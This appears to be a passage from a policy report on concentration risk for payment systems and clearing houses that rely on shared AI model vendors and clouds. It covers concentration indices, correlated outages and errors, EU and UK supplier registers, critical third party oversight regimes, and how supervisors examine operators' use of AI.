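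Ownership can also connect the layers. The Financial Stability Board reports that large technology companies increasingly combine chips, cloud services and models, and sometimes set prices or conditions that discourage customers from using other companies' technology. It therefore suggests counting the critical services that depend on one provider or on closely connected providers. An operator that buys its model from one company and its cloud service from that company's parent may have only one independent supplier, even though it has two contracts.

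### Five operators and two models

Suppose five payment system operators each buy screening software from a different supplier, and each handles a fifth of all alerts. A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the market shares in per cent. For these five applications, the index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. With a single supplier, it would be 100² = 10,000, the maximum.

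Four of the applications use the same model, and the fifth uses another vendor's. The shares at the model layer are therefore 80% and 20%, and the index is 80² + 20² = 6,800. If both vendors ran their models on the same cloud, the index at the cloud layer would be 10,000.

The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. That threshold is not much use here, because five equal operators with one supplier each score at least 2,000, even if they all use different suppliers. Comparing the layers with one another is more informative.

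The index does not show how often operators would fail together. Suppose each model is down 1% of the time, about 88 hours a year, and that different models fail independently. If all five operators had separate models, the chance that at least four were down at a given moment would be 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵, or about 5 in 100 million. If four shared a model, all four would be down whenever that model was, so the chance would be 1%.

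| Chance at a given moment | Five separate models | Four operators share one model |
|---|---|---|
| A particular operator is down | 1% | 1% |
| At least one operator is down | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| At least four operators are down | 5 in 100 million | 1% |
| All five operators are down | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

At least four operators would be down at the same time for about a second and a half a year if they all used separate models, but for about 88 hours if four shared one. Each operator would be down 1% of the time in both cases, so it couldn't detect the difference from its own records. A supervisor who counted only the hours when at least one operator was down might even conclude that sharing had made the system safer, because overlapping outages reduce that total.

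The figure of 5 in 100 million depends heavily on the models failing independently. If all five models ran on one cloud that was down 0.1% of the time, the chance of losing at least four would be at least 0.1%, about 20,000 times higher. So operators gain much less from choosing different models if those models run on the same cloud.

The index also depends on whether one counts vendors or model versions. Suppose the four operators that share a vendor use two versions of its model, two operators on each. By version, the index is 40² + 40² + 20² = 3,600. This is the better guide to the damage from a faulty update, which may affect only one version. The index by vendor, 6,800, is more relevant to outages, because a vendor's fault can stop several of its models at once, as Anthropic's did on 23 November.

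Operators also differ in importance. If the fifth operator handled half of all alerts and the other four an eighth each, the index at the model layer would fall to 5,000. Infrastructures should probably be weighted by the value of payments or the size of positions that would be held up. One of the Financial Stability Board's suggested indicators uses each institution's share of the financial sector's assets, which suits banks but could greatly understate the importance of a payment system that owns little and moves billions of pounds a day.

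### The same wrong answer in several places

A wrong answer is harder to notice than an outage. When a shared model gives several institutions the same wrong answer, their agreement makes that answer look more reliable.

Suppose a dealer belongs to three clearing houses. Its accounts show £2 billion in cash, but a note discloses that £1.8 billion of this is pledged to lenders. Each clearing house uses the same model to summarise the accounts, and the model leaves out the note. All three conclude that the dealer could easily meet a large margin call. The dealer's banks may reach the same conclusion if they use the model too. A supervisor who compares the assessments may be reassured that they agree.

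If each clearing house had a 5% chance of missing the note and their errors were independent, all three would miss it about once in 8,000 cases. If they always made the same mistakes, all three would miss it once in 20 cases. The rate for clearing houses that share a model probably lies in between, because they give it different instructions and its output varies somewhat at random.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because their errors are often correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test results and a CV-screening task. On one of the test sets, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer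 made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

These experiments tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, mostly on multiple-choice questions rather than a clearing house's work. The 60% figure also cannot be applied directly to screening. A model can only close an alert or send it to an investigator, so two models that are both wrong about an alert always give the same answer. An operator that uses a second model to check the first should instead measure, on its own alerts, how often the second misses the alerts that the first misses. Suppose each model misses 1% of the alerts that deserve investigation. If their errors are independent,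 both will miss one such alert in 10,000. If the second misses 30% of the alerts that the first misses, both will miss 30 in 10,000.

Criminals can also exploit shared errors. If a fraudster discovers that a certain payment reference causes one operator's model to close an alert, the same wording may work at every operator that uses that model, and perhaps at some that use a different one.

The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that few authorities collect data on whether AI makes institutions act alike. It offers only indirect indicators. One is the number of institutions that use each widely used model, along with the data behind it. Another is how much autonomy AI has in trading and lending. Direct indicators, such as stress tests of how models interact, were not available at the time.

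An authority could get more direct evidence by giving several operators the same 300 invented alerts, all of which deserve investigation. If two operators each missed nine and their errors were independent, they would share 0.27 misses on average, so five shared misses would be a clear warning. Some overlap would come from alerts that anyone would find hard, so the authority should also give the set to experienced analysts who work without a model.

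### How concentrated is the market?

The best-known UK figures, now dated, come from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The top three model providers accounted for 44% of all mentions of providers by firms, up from 18% in 2022. These shares do not measure how much work each company's models did. The newer finding that outside suppliers provide AI in 53% of high-materiality systems shows that firms rely on other companies, but not whether they rely on the same ones.

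More recent estimates of market share cover businesses in general. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns a stake in Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares give an index of about 2,800 to 2,900, depending on how the remaining 12% is divided. If five operators chose vendors at random in these proportions, there would be about an even chance of at least three picking the same one, and a 12% chance of at least four doing so. The example of four operators sharing a model is therefore more concentrated than one would expect by chance, but still plausible. Operators have similar needs and talk to the same advisers, which makes them more likely to choose the same vendor.

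Such estimates go out of date quickly. The same firm put OpenAI's share of the market in 2023 at half. Yet fewer than half of the authorities that answered the Financial Stability Board's survey in early 2025 collected data on AI every year, and none collected it more often. Their definitions also varied. A bank that adapts a vendor's model for its own use may report the result as "third-party" or as "internally developed", and if it uses the second label, the data won't show that it relies on a vendor.

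Supervisors can also use outages to find shared dependence. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Investors evidently relied on ChatGPT enough for its absence to show in the market. After each large outage, a supervisor could ask every operator which tasks slowed down or stopped. The answers might reveal a model that an operator did not know it was using.

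### Which reports would show the dependence

Incident reports show shared dependence after a failure has caused damage. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents under DORA in 2025, 29% of which began with a failure at a third party. These figures come from the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. Each affected firm files its own report, so a single failure at a large supplier can appear as dozens of incidents, and the total is a poor measure of how many separate failures occurred.

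About a third of the incidents affected more than one country, and 8% affected more than ten. But fewer than 18% affected other financial institutions that dealt with the reporting firm. The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that firms may have contained the problems quickly. They plan to link incident reports more closely with the register of suppliers that DORA also requires, which would help them trace several incidents to one company.

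That register could reveal shared suppliers before anything fails. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) requires a firm to record all its direct suppliers of technology services as rank 1. Subcontractors have rank 2 or higher, and the firm states which company receives each one's service so that an authority can trace the chain. The firm must list subcontractors mainly where their failure would impair a critical or important function. It also rates how far such a function relies on the service, on a four-point scale from "not significant" to "full reliance".

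From 18 March 2027, UK rules will require a similar yearly register of material third-party arrangements. Under the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2026), the register will cover UK clearing houses, depositories and recognised payment system operators, and some of their service providers. The Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA will use the same templates, so they could compare operators' suppliers with those of banks and investment firms.

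The Financial Conduct Authority's *Material Third Party Reporting* (2026) includes "Artificial intelligence & machine learning" as a type of service in its guidance on completing the templates. A company that supplies another supplier has rank 2, as in the EU, but firms should list only the most critical parts of the chain. The Bank of England's *Summary of the changes to the Material Third Party Reporting* lists every field in the final templates, and none is for a model's name or version. An operator could put these in the short description of the service, but authorities could not reliably count models named in free text.

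| | EU register | UK register from March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing houses and depositories | Yes | Yes |
| Payment system operators | No | Recognised operators |
| Separate category for AI | No | Yes |
| Vendor behind bought software | If it supports a critical or important function | If it is a critical part of a material arrangement |
| Model name and version | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

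Both registers can therefore record the model vendor, but they don't reliably show which model an operator uses. If an operator gets a model through a cloud provider that offers models from several developers, the entry may name only the cloud provider. Open-weight models also fit the registers poorly, because an operator can download one without signing a service contract. The UK definition covers arrangements "of any form", and the Financial Conduct Authority gives AI models and open source software as examples of third-party arrangements. But the EU register is built around contracts for technology services, so a downloaded model might not appear in it.

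Missing entries could seriously distort the result. Suppose two of the four operators that share a model do not know which vendor their software supplier uses. If an authority counts each of their models as a separate one, it will record shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and calculate an index of 2,800 instead of 6,800. Authorities should therefore publish the share of entries with an unknown model alongside any index, or at least calculate the worst case.

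Timing creates another gap, because each UK register will describe arrangements on a single date and firms will have 90 days to submit it. Between registers, operators must notify the Bank of significant changes. These include a change of key subcontractor, so the Bank should hear if a software supplier switches to another model vendor. The examples of significant changes don't include a new version from the same vendor, although it could alter the model's answers at every operator that uses it.

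The UK register will include each firm's own rating of how easily it could replace the supplier. The consultation draft also had a field for the alternative supplier's name, but the Bank of England removed it as no longer necessary for data analysis. This is a loss because four operators could all plan to switch to the same backup vendor. Each could truthfully report that its main vendor was replaceable, and the authorities would have no simple way to see that the plans conflicted.

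Incident reports will not supply the missing information on wrong answers. The Bank of England says the new incident reports exclude near misses, though operators may still have to disclose them under the seventh Fundamental Rule. If three operators each caught one odd recommendation from the same model, each might reasonably think it too minor to report, but an authority that heard about all three could recognise a pattern. The Bank intends to share anonymised findings on industry-wide trends where appropriate, which could also help operators learn how many others depend on the same vendors.

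### When sharing a vendor is the better choice

A large vendor may be more reliable than a small one. CPMI-IOSCO acknowledge that large suppliers can provide specialist expertise more cheaply, and the Financial Stability Board says that well-resourced suppliers can improve resilience. Suppose four operators share a model that is down 0.1% of the time, while separate models from smaller vendors would each be down 1% of the time. Each operator would then be without its model for about 9 hours a year instead of 88.

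The drawback is that the systems lose those hours together. Sharing a vendor that is ten times as reliable still does less harm overall, unless four failures at once are more than ten times as bad as the same four failures on different days. Simultaneous failures are hardly worse for drafting notices to members. They might be more than ten times as bad for screening payments, because a bank that cannot pay through one system may be able to use another only if that one is working.

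Operators at the roundtable also told CPMI-IOSCO that every new supplier brings new risks and administrative work. An operator that sends every alert to two vendors has two contracts to negotiate, two models to test and two companies that could leak its data. If each vendor has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, using two instead of one roughly doubles the operator's exposure. The Financial Stability Board likewise warns that too many providers can make an institution's systems hard to manage.

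The system can become more diverse if operators choose different vendors from one another, even if each operator uses only one. But no operator has much reason to be the first to choose differently. If the best model misses 1% of the alerts that deserve investigation and the next best misses 1.5%, an operator that picks the second for the sake of diversity bears the extra misses itself, while the benefit is spread across every institution that depends on these systems. Supervisors could ask operators to consider diversity, but they would take on some responsibility for the result if they steered an operator towards a weaker model.

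Operators may be able to replace a model more easily than a cloud provider. Moving to another cloud can mean redesigning the operator's systems, whereas most models take in text and return text, so an engineer may be able to connect a new one in a day. The Financial Stability Board says that open-weight models can reduce dependence on particular providers, although agents may increase it because they connect to many of a firm's other tools. An index of 6,800 would matter much less if operators could switch models within an hour.

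But connecting a model takes much less time than testing it. The payment system operator in the earlier example needed 77 days to adopt a new version, so it could only switch quickly to a model it had already tested. The operators also have to avoid all switching to the same vendor. If the shared model failed and all four moved to the fifth operator's vendor, that vendor's load from the five would rise fivefold in an hour, and the index would go from 6,800 to 10,000. And if the operators' models all give the same wrong answer, being able to switch easily doesn't help until someone discovers the error.

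## Bringing model vendors under direct oversight

Suppose a register shows that 400 institutions depend on one model vendor. Better backup equipment would cost the vendor £2 million a year and save each institution £20,000 a year in disruption. The total saving is £8 million a year, so the equipment is worth buying. But no customer would pay more than £20,000 a year towards it, and each would rather the others paid. An authority that oversees the vendor directly can require the improvement on behalf of all 400. It can also demand information that the vendor would refuse to give a small customer, and examine the vendor once instead of having 400 auditors ask much the same questions.

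Suppliers of all kinds already cause many failures. Firms attributed 27% of the incidents they reported to the FCA in 2025 to third parties, according to Francis and Dixon in *Strengthening resilience across an increasingly interconnected financial system*. Of those incidents, 37% were cyber-related.

### Swift and the five expectations in Annex F

The longest-running international example of such oversight is that of Swift, the messaging network, which central banks agreed in 1998 to oversee together. The National Bank of Belgium leads because Swift is based in Belgium, and the Bank of England takes part in the international forum of overseers. The overseers have relied mainly on persuasion rather than legal powers, which works partly because Swift is a cooperative owned by financial institutions, many of which the same central banks supervise. A model vendor would have less reason to cooperate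 because most of its customers are outside finance.

Swift's overseers developed five expectations, which Annex F of the PFMI extended in 2012 to other critical service providers:

| Expectation | What the provider should do | What a supervisor might ask a model vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify its operational and financial risks, with oversight by its board and independent auditors | Which cloud providers could stop your service? |
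| Information security | Protect data and control changes to its systems | Who can alter the live model? |
| Reliability and resilience | Plan and test its recovery, and report incidents | How quickly could you restore the model at another site? |
| Technology planning | Plan for the whole life of the technology it uses | When will you retire this version? |
| Communication with users | Give users enough information to manage their own risks | How do you tell customers that answers may change? |

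CPSS-IOSCO published a draft method for assessing providers in 2013 and the final version a year later. The draft predates today's language models, but two of its questions suit them. One is whether a provider has tested its capacity to serve several infrastructures at peak demand at once, which could happen if they all switched to the same backup model. The other is how far the provider consults infrastructures about changes that affect them, and whether they take part in the tests.

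A supervisor can check a provider directly, or give the expectations to the operator and have it obtain assurances from the provider. Direct checks are difficult if the provider is abroad, in which case CPSS-IOSCO suggest working through the foreign authorities. Going through the operator is easier to set up, but it fails when the operator has too little bargaining power to get an answer. Either way, the assessment covers only services essential to the infrastructure, which would exclude a model that drafts holiday notices.

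Swift is subject to oversight, but a fault there still halted CHAPS in July 2024. Oversight also did not stop thieves from breaking into Bangladesh Bank's systems in 2016 and using Swift messages to steal $81 million. The weakness was in the bank's systems rather than Swift's network, and Swift responded by setting mandatory security controls for its users. Similarly, a customer of a well-run model vendor could write bad instructions that cause the model to close the wrong alerts.

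### The UK's critical third parties

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers the financial regulators oversee directly. It may designate a supplier as a critical third party only if it believes that a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the Treasury to consider how heavily essential activities depend on those services, and how many firms and infrastructures use them. The regulators usually recommend candidates. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the Treasury designates individual legal entities, not whole corporate groups.

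A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* compares to the high-level principles for regulated firms. It must also test its services against severe scenarios, assess itself, and report incidents in stages to regulators and affected customers, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The regulators can require a review by an outside expert. Other rules cover the supplier's own supply chain, how it manages changes, and how it ends a service.

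The regulators can give a critical third party directions, censure it publicly, or restrict it from serving financial firms, but they cannot fine it. A restriction would be hard to use against a supplier that many institutions cannot do without, because it could cause the disruption the regime is meant to prevent.

The regime began in January 2025, but the first designations took effect only on 13 July 2026. They cover British or European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The law does not limit the number of designations, although the Treasury expects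 it to stay small.

### The EU's list of 19

The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology providers under DORA on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they began with firms' registers of suppliers, then assessed each candidate's importance to the system, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. Each company could respond before the final decision.

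National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* names eight of the 19 companies on DORA's list of critical technology providers, including IBM, Bloomberg, Orange and the London Stock Exchange Group. DORA does not cover payment system operators, so the registers behind the list don't show which suppliers those operators use. A vendor that matters mainly to payment systems could therefore look less important than it is.

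Each provider has a lead overseer, supported by joint examination teams. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third-party providers* puts the staff at about 30 supervisors, or fewer than two per provider. The supervisors can assess a provider's incident reporting, subcontracting and security, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025).

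Unlike the UK regulators, the lead overseer can impose financial penalties. If a provider refuses information or an inspection, the penalty can reach 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

The overseer can only recommend improvements. If the provider rejects a recommendation, national authorities may, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend or stop using the service. Those firms would then have to find a replacement because of the provider's decision, much as an operator bears the consequences when a vendor refuses a contract term.

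### Do any designations cover language models?

No authority appears to have designated a company for its language models by early December 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the UK's nine designated suppliers or the 19 on the EU's 2025 list. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models, but the Treasury described the companies it designated in July as the largest cloud providers to UK finance.

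Overseers of a cloud provider may still be able to examine some of the models that run on its machines. It depends on how the operator obtains the model:

| Route | What the overseers of a designated cloud provider can probably examine |
|---|---|
| Through the cloud provider's model service | The service, if they consider it systemic, and how the provider manages the model's developer |
| Direct from a vendor that rents the provider's machines | The machines, but not the vendor's updates |
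| Inside bought software | Any designated cloud service beneath the software |
| Open weights on the operator's own machines | Nothing |

In the UK, the first route depends on whether the regulators treat the model service as one of the systemic services they oversee, since the regime does not cover the provider's wider business. It also matters which legal entity they oversee. The company that sells a model to a clearing house may be a European subsidiary, while another company in the same group trains the model. The regulators could ask the subsidiary how it controls updates, but might learn little about the training.

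A second limit is that the UK regime concerns the resilience of services, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). In the running example, the June update made the screening model much worse without interrupting the service. The regulators could use the change control rules to ask how the vendor had tested the update. It is less clear that they could require the model to screen payments accurately, since accuracy also depends on the software supplier's instructions and the alerts themselves.

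After the July designations, Meg Hillier, chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, said the government might one day need to go further and consider designating specific AI firms. The Mills Review, an independent report for the FCA, expected much critical financial infrastructure to run on AI by 2030. According to HSF Kramer, the review recommended closer coordination between the rules on operational resilience and those on critical third parties.

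A separate proposal would extend cyber security law to model developers. The UK government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith's critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), says the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November.

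The details would come in later regulations, after consultation. Smith's examples are an energy company and a data centre that use a model. It is unclear whether clearing-house supervisors could use the new powers. Even if they could, a test of whether a model helps hackers would not show whether it reads sanctions alerts correctly.

### American powers that follow the service

US supervisors can examine a supplier without first designating it. Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, lets regulators designate infrastructures as systemically important, and they named eight in 2012, including CHIPS, CLS and the securities depository DTC. If another company performs a service integral to the operation of a designated infrastructure, the infrastructure's supervisor may examine that service as if the infrastructure performed it on its own premises.

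Existing law could cover a model vendor, but a supervisor would first have to show that the model was integral to the infrastructure. A model would probably qualify if a payment system could not release payments until the model had read the alerts, but it might not if staff could easily take over the work. The vendor could also object that it serves the infrastructure's software supplier, not the infrastructure.

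The Bank Service Company Act gives bank regulators a similar power over companies that perform services for banks. Regulators have used it for decades, mainly to examine companies that process banks' transactions and accounts. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia to review its cloud business.

There is much less public evidence of how supervisors have used Title VIII's power over suppliers. They generally keep examinations confidential, so they may have used the power without disclosing it. But an operator cannot rely on findings it never sees, or assume that anyone has examined its model vendor.

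### How the Bank of England came to fine Vocalink

The UK can also bring a payment system's supplier under full supervision. In April 2018 the Treasury specified Vocalink, the Faster Payments supplier, as a service provider to recognised payment systems. Seven years later, the Bank of England fined Vocalink, the first time it had fined a financial market infrastructure firm.

The case began with a consultant's review in late 2020, which found weaknesses in Vocalink's systems and controls. In June 2021 the Bank directed the company to fix them by the end of January 2022, and later extended the deadline by four weeks. The Bank of England's *Final Notice* (2025) describes what went wrong:

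- Vocalink already had a repair programme and used it to meet the direction. In September 2021 its risk function warned that nobody had matched the programme's tasks to the direction's requirements.
- Between November 2021 and February 2022, an outside consultant reported that some of the original problems remained. Only a few people in the business saw the most negative reports, and the board was not among them.
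- On 28 February 2022 Vocalink told the Bank that it had complied. The Bank required it to appoint an independent expert, whose draft report in May concluded that it had not.
- Vocalink's lawyers then found one of the negative reports. The board noted that the company would not have signed the confirmation had the board known about it.

FStech's *Bank of England fines Mastercard's Vocalink £11.9m for compliance failures* reports that the fine would have been £20 million without reductions for cooperation and settlement. Vocalink said the problems had not affected its service to consumers and businesses.

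The Bank had the legal power to order an independent examination. A customer would have found it hard to achieve the same result without that power. The supplier had a risk function, internal auditors, consultants and a board, and it still gave the Bank a wrong answer. An operator relying on a model vendor's certificate would be even less likely to notice such a mistake.

The Bank imposed the fine more than three years after Vocalink missed the deadline, and a model vendor might replace its models several times in that period. Vocalink is also a British company whose main business is payments infrastructure, so it could not realistically leave the market. The Treasury could try to specify a model vendor in the same way, but only if the vendor's service formed part of the arrangements that make up a payment system. A model inside a supplier's screening software would probably be too remote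 to qualify.

### Should authorities designate a model vendor?

The UK legal test depends on the damage a vendor could cause to the financial system, so wide use alone is not enough. An outage of a model that 400 banks use to write emails would be a nuisance, but an outage of one that five payment systems need to release payments could threaten confidence within hours. The Treasury will have better evidence once the UK registers of suppliers begin in March 2027. But the first designations came more than 18 months after the regime started, and institutions can become dependent on a model faster than that. The regulators should therefore start talking to the largest vendors before they are sure that any of them meets the test.

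Direct oversight could create moral hazard, because an operator that believes the authorities are overseeing its vendor may spend less on its own fallback. A board facing a £300,000 bill for a second model could cite the vendor's designation as a reason to wait a year. The Treasury has tried to prevent this by stating that firms remain accountable for their suppliers. Supervisors could check whether that works by comparing how many tested fallbacks operators had before and after their cloud providers were designated.

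Designation could also attract customers to the largest vendor by making it look safer than an unsupervised rival. The system would then depend even more on one company. UK rules forbid a designated supplier from presenting its status as an endorsement, but customers could still see it as one.

One objection is that designation could give operators false comfort. The Treasury told Parliament in a letter that designation implies no judgement on the "quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services. A vendor might have excellent data centres and a model that misses half of all transliterated names. An operator should therefore treat designation as evidence that someone is examining the vendor's resilience, and still run its own tests. The objection is a good reason to explain the regime clearly, but it does not justify leaving the vendor's data centres unexamined.

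Overlapping oversight between countries is already a practical problem. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Bloomberg all appear on both the UK and EU lists. If ten countries each asked for a separate scenario test, a vendor would spend much of its effort repeating the same exercise. Bloomberg's European director responded to its UK designation by calling for "a coherent global approach", according to Wraight. UK and EU authorities have signed a memorandum on sharing information.

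Swift's overseers avoid much of this duplication by having one central bank lead. The leading American vendors would be harder to oversee this way, because the natural lead authority would be in the United States. Regulators there have no equivalent regime and have recently proposed less prescriptive guidance on banks' suppliers. Other countries could not leave oversight to American regulators alone. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders".

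Vendors can update models faster than supervisors review them. In 2025, OpenAI began to reverse a faulty GPT-4o update within three days, so a yearly inspection would have missed the whole episode. A supervisor that certified one version of a model would have to start again with the next. It would do better to examine how the vendor tests updates, whom it warns and how quickly it can restore the old version, because those procedures should last longer than any one model. It could then require the vendor to report faulty updates promptly.

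Vendors may stop serving a small group of regulated customers if oversight costs more than their business is worth. In a hypothetical case where oversight costs a vendor £5 million a year and its UK financial customers pay £200 million, the vendor has a strong reason to stay. If the only customers affected are 20 operators paying a total of £225,000, the vendor would probably stop serving them. Designation is therefore less likely to drive a vendor away if it covers services to the whole financial sector. Even then, the vendor might continue to serve banks but change its terms to prohibit use in payment screening.

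The EU also requires designated providers based outside the bloc to set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. Financial firms may no longer use providers that fail to do so.

The evidence on departures is indirect. Smith cites research that vendors delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These figures suggest that vendors treat countries differently, but designation cannot explain them because no vendor had been designated for its models. A delay would do little harm to an operator that already needs 77 days to test a new version. Losing the version it already uses would be much worse, so a designated vendor's duties should include a notice period long enough for its customers to move.

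## How supervisors can examine processes that run on AI

An operator can use a model badly even when the vendor that supplies it is well run. The operator's own supervisor is responsible for detecting this, and most of the supervisor's methods predate language models.

### How supervisors examine an operator today

The Bank of England's annual report on infrastructures describes regular and targeted checks. Each kind would reveal something different about the payment system operator that uses a language model to screen 5,000 alerts a day.

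| Method | What happens | What it could reveal about the screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The operator reports on its important services, impact tolerances and recovery plans | Whether the operator says it could manage without the model |
| Periodic Risk Review | Supervisors assess the whole operator every two years | Whether anyone senior is responsible for the model |
| Targeted review | Specialists examine one subject, such as outsourcing, incident handling or a risk model | A great deal, if they choose screening |
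| Penetration test (CBEST) | Testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the operator | Whether an intruder could alter the model's instructions |
| Supervisory college | Foreign authorities meet to discuss an operator they all depend on | Whether other countries have found faults with the same model |

The Bank of England runs supervisory colleges for each UK clearing house and for Visa Europe. When a foreign operator serves the UK, the Bank defers to the home supervisor if it can, an approach it calls informed reliance. This saves work, but if the home supervisor has never examined the operator's language models, the Bank may not have either.

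Supervisors of clearing houses have dashboards that track margin, collateral and default funds. A faulty change to a margin model might show up there within a day, but a wrongly closed sanctions alert would not, because the payment it flagged would settle like any other.

### Two years between reviews

The Bank moved all operators to a two-year review cycle to reduce the burden on them and let supervisors concentrate their effort. Model vendors release new versions much more often. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between August and December 2025. An operator would not adopt every release, but one that changed versions twice a year would do so four times between reviews.

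The June update to the screening model added 38 wrong recommendations a month. If an update like this went unnoticed and arrived at a random point in the two-year review cycle, the next review would be a year away on average, and the model would make about 450 additional wrong recommendations before then.

This case is pessimistic, because supervisors talk to operators between reviews, operators have to tell the Bank about significant changes to important supplier arrangements, and an operator that plants test alerts would probably find the fault within a week. The long gap matters most for operators that test badly, and supervisors don't know in advance which operators these are. After each major version change, the operator could rerun a fixed set of cases and send in the results. This check would take both sides an afternoon.

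The Bank has proposed new criteria for which changes to clearing houses' margin models need its review, and much shorter timelines for those reviews. It intends to maintain standards through ongoing supervision and reviews after the event. That may work for margin, since the market soon shows whether a clearing house collected enough. If supervisors took the same approach to language models, they would depend much more on the quality of their later examinations.

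### How much capacity do supervisors have?

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It draws on a survey of 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other financial authorities, across 151 jurisdictions. About 20% of the authorities reported advanced adoption of AI, meaning they were scaling it up or it was transforming their work, compared with 40% of financial firms. A third of the authorities were running pilots, and 48% were still exploring AI or not using it.

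International bodies such as the IMF helped to distribute the survey, so the respondents were not a random sample. The 20% figure also measures how far authorities use AI themselves, and an authority could use it widely without knowing how to examine someone else's. The obstacles the authorities reported are more informative: 48% mentioned a lack of training, 47% a lack of talent and 45% their technology. Authorities with those gaps would struggle to judge an operator's test results.

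There seem to be no public figures on how many of the Bank of England's infrastructure supervisors can test a language model, or on what it pays them. Its fee statement for 2026/27 gives some idea of what it can afford, with a levy of £18 million on infrastructures, compared with £345 million for the Prudential Regulation Authority. If a specialist cost £200,000 a year including overheads, a team of five would take up nearly 6% of the infrastructure levy. That seems affordable, but operators pay the levy and already object to some of the costs it covers. The European clearing houses' association opposes including the cost of developing policy in the annual fee, according to Mondo Visione's *EACH Advocates For Proportionate And Predictable FMI Supervisory Fees* (2026).

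An internal evaluation might show whether the Bank of England has the right skills. Its *Independent Evaluation Office* page says that the Bank's governing body commissioned a study of infrastructure supervision in 2024, to start in autumn 2025. The annual report confirms that the study took place in 2026, but no findings appear to have been published by early December. CPMI-IOSCO's peer review gave the UK's rules for payment systems the highest available rating, but it compared the UK's legal and oversight framework with the PFMI, so it is little help in judging whether examiners could find a fault in a model.

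Supervisors also lack data. To help close the gaps described earlier, the Financial Stability Board has suggested indicators in six areas, according to A-Team Insight. These include how widely firms use AI, which suppliers they rely on, and the fraud and disinformation that AI makes easier. The Bank's survey of AI use takes place every two years, so it has the same weakness as the review cycle.

### IOSCO's toolkit, layer by layer

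IOSCO, the body of securities regulators that co-wrote the PFMI, published a non-binding toolkit for examining firms' use of AI on 25 May 2026. The toolkit covers capital markets, so it suits clearing houses and depositories best, but a payment system's supervisor could easily borrow from it. IOSCO also issued the tools as a separate document for examiners to take on site visits, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026).

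The first layer helps a supervisor decide where to look by setting out areas of risk such as governance, model risk, transparency, cyber security and operational resilience. In IA's podcast for investment managers, *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, said supervisors should weigh how complex a system is, how closely people oversee it, and how much harm it could do. The screening model would score highly on harm because a wrongly released payment is final.

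The second layer contains questions for firms in four areas: governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting. It also includes suggested sources that examiners can use to check whether a firm's answers match what it does. Nathanail expects a firm to be able to show how it chose its vendor, that it understood what it was buying, and that it can shut the system down.

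The third layer consists of indicators that track AI use over time and across firms, including how many pilots go on to full use. For infrastructures, a supervisor might add the number of critical services that depend on a language model and the share of those services that have a tested fallback.

The toolkit leaves the supervisor to decide what counts as a good answer. An operator could answer every question about governance fluently while its model closed the wrong alerts, so the supervisor also needs to run its own tests.

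### Examining the alert-closing model

Suppose three examiners spend three weeks reviewing the payment system operator's screening model. Each day, the model recommends closing about 4,500 alerts, subject to analysts' approval.

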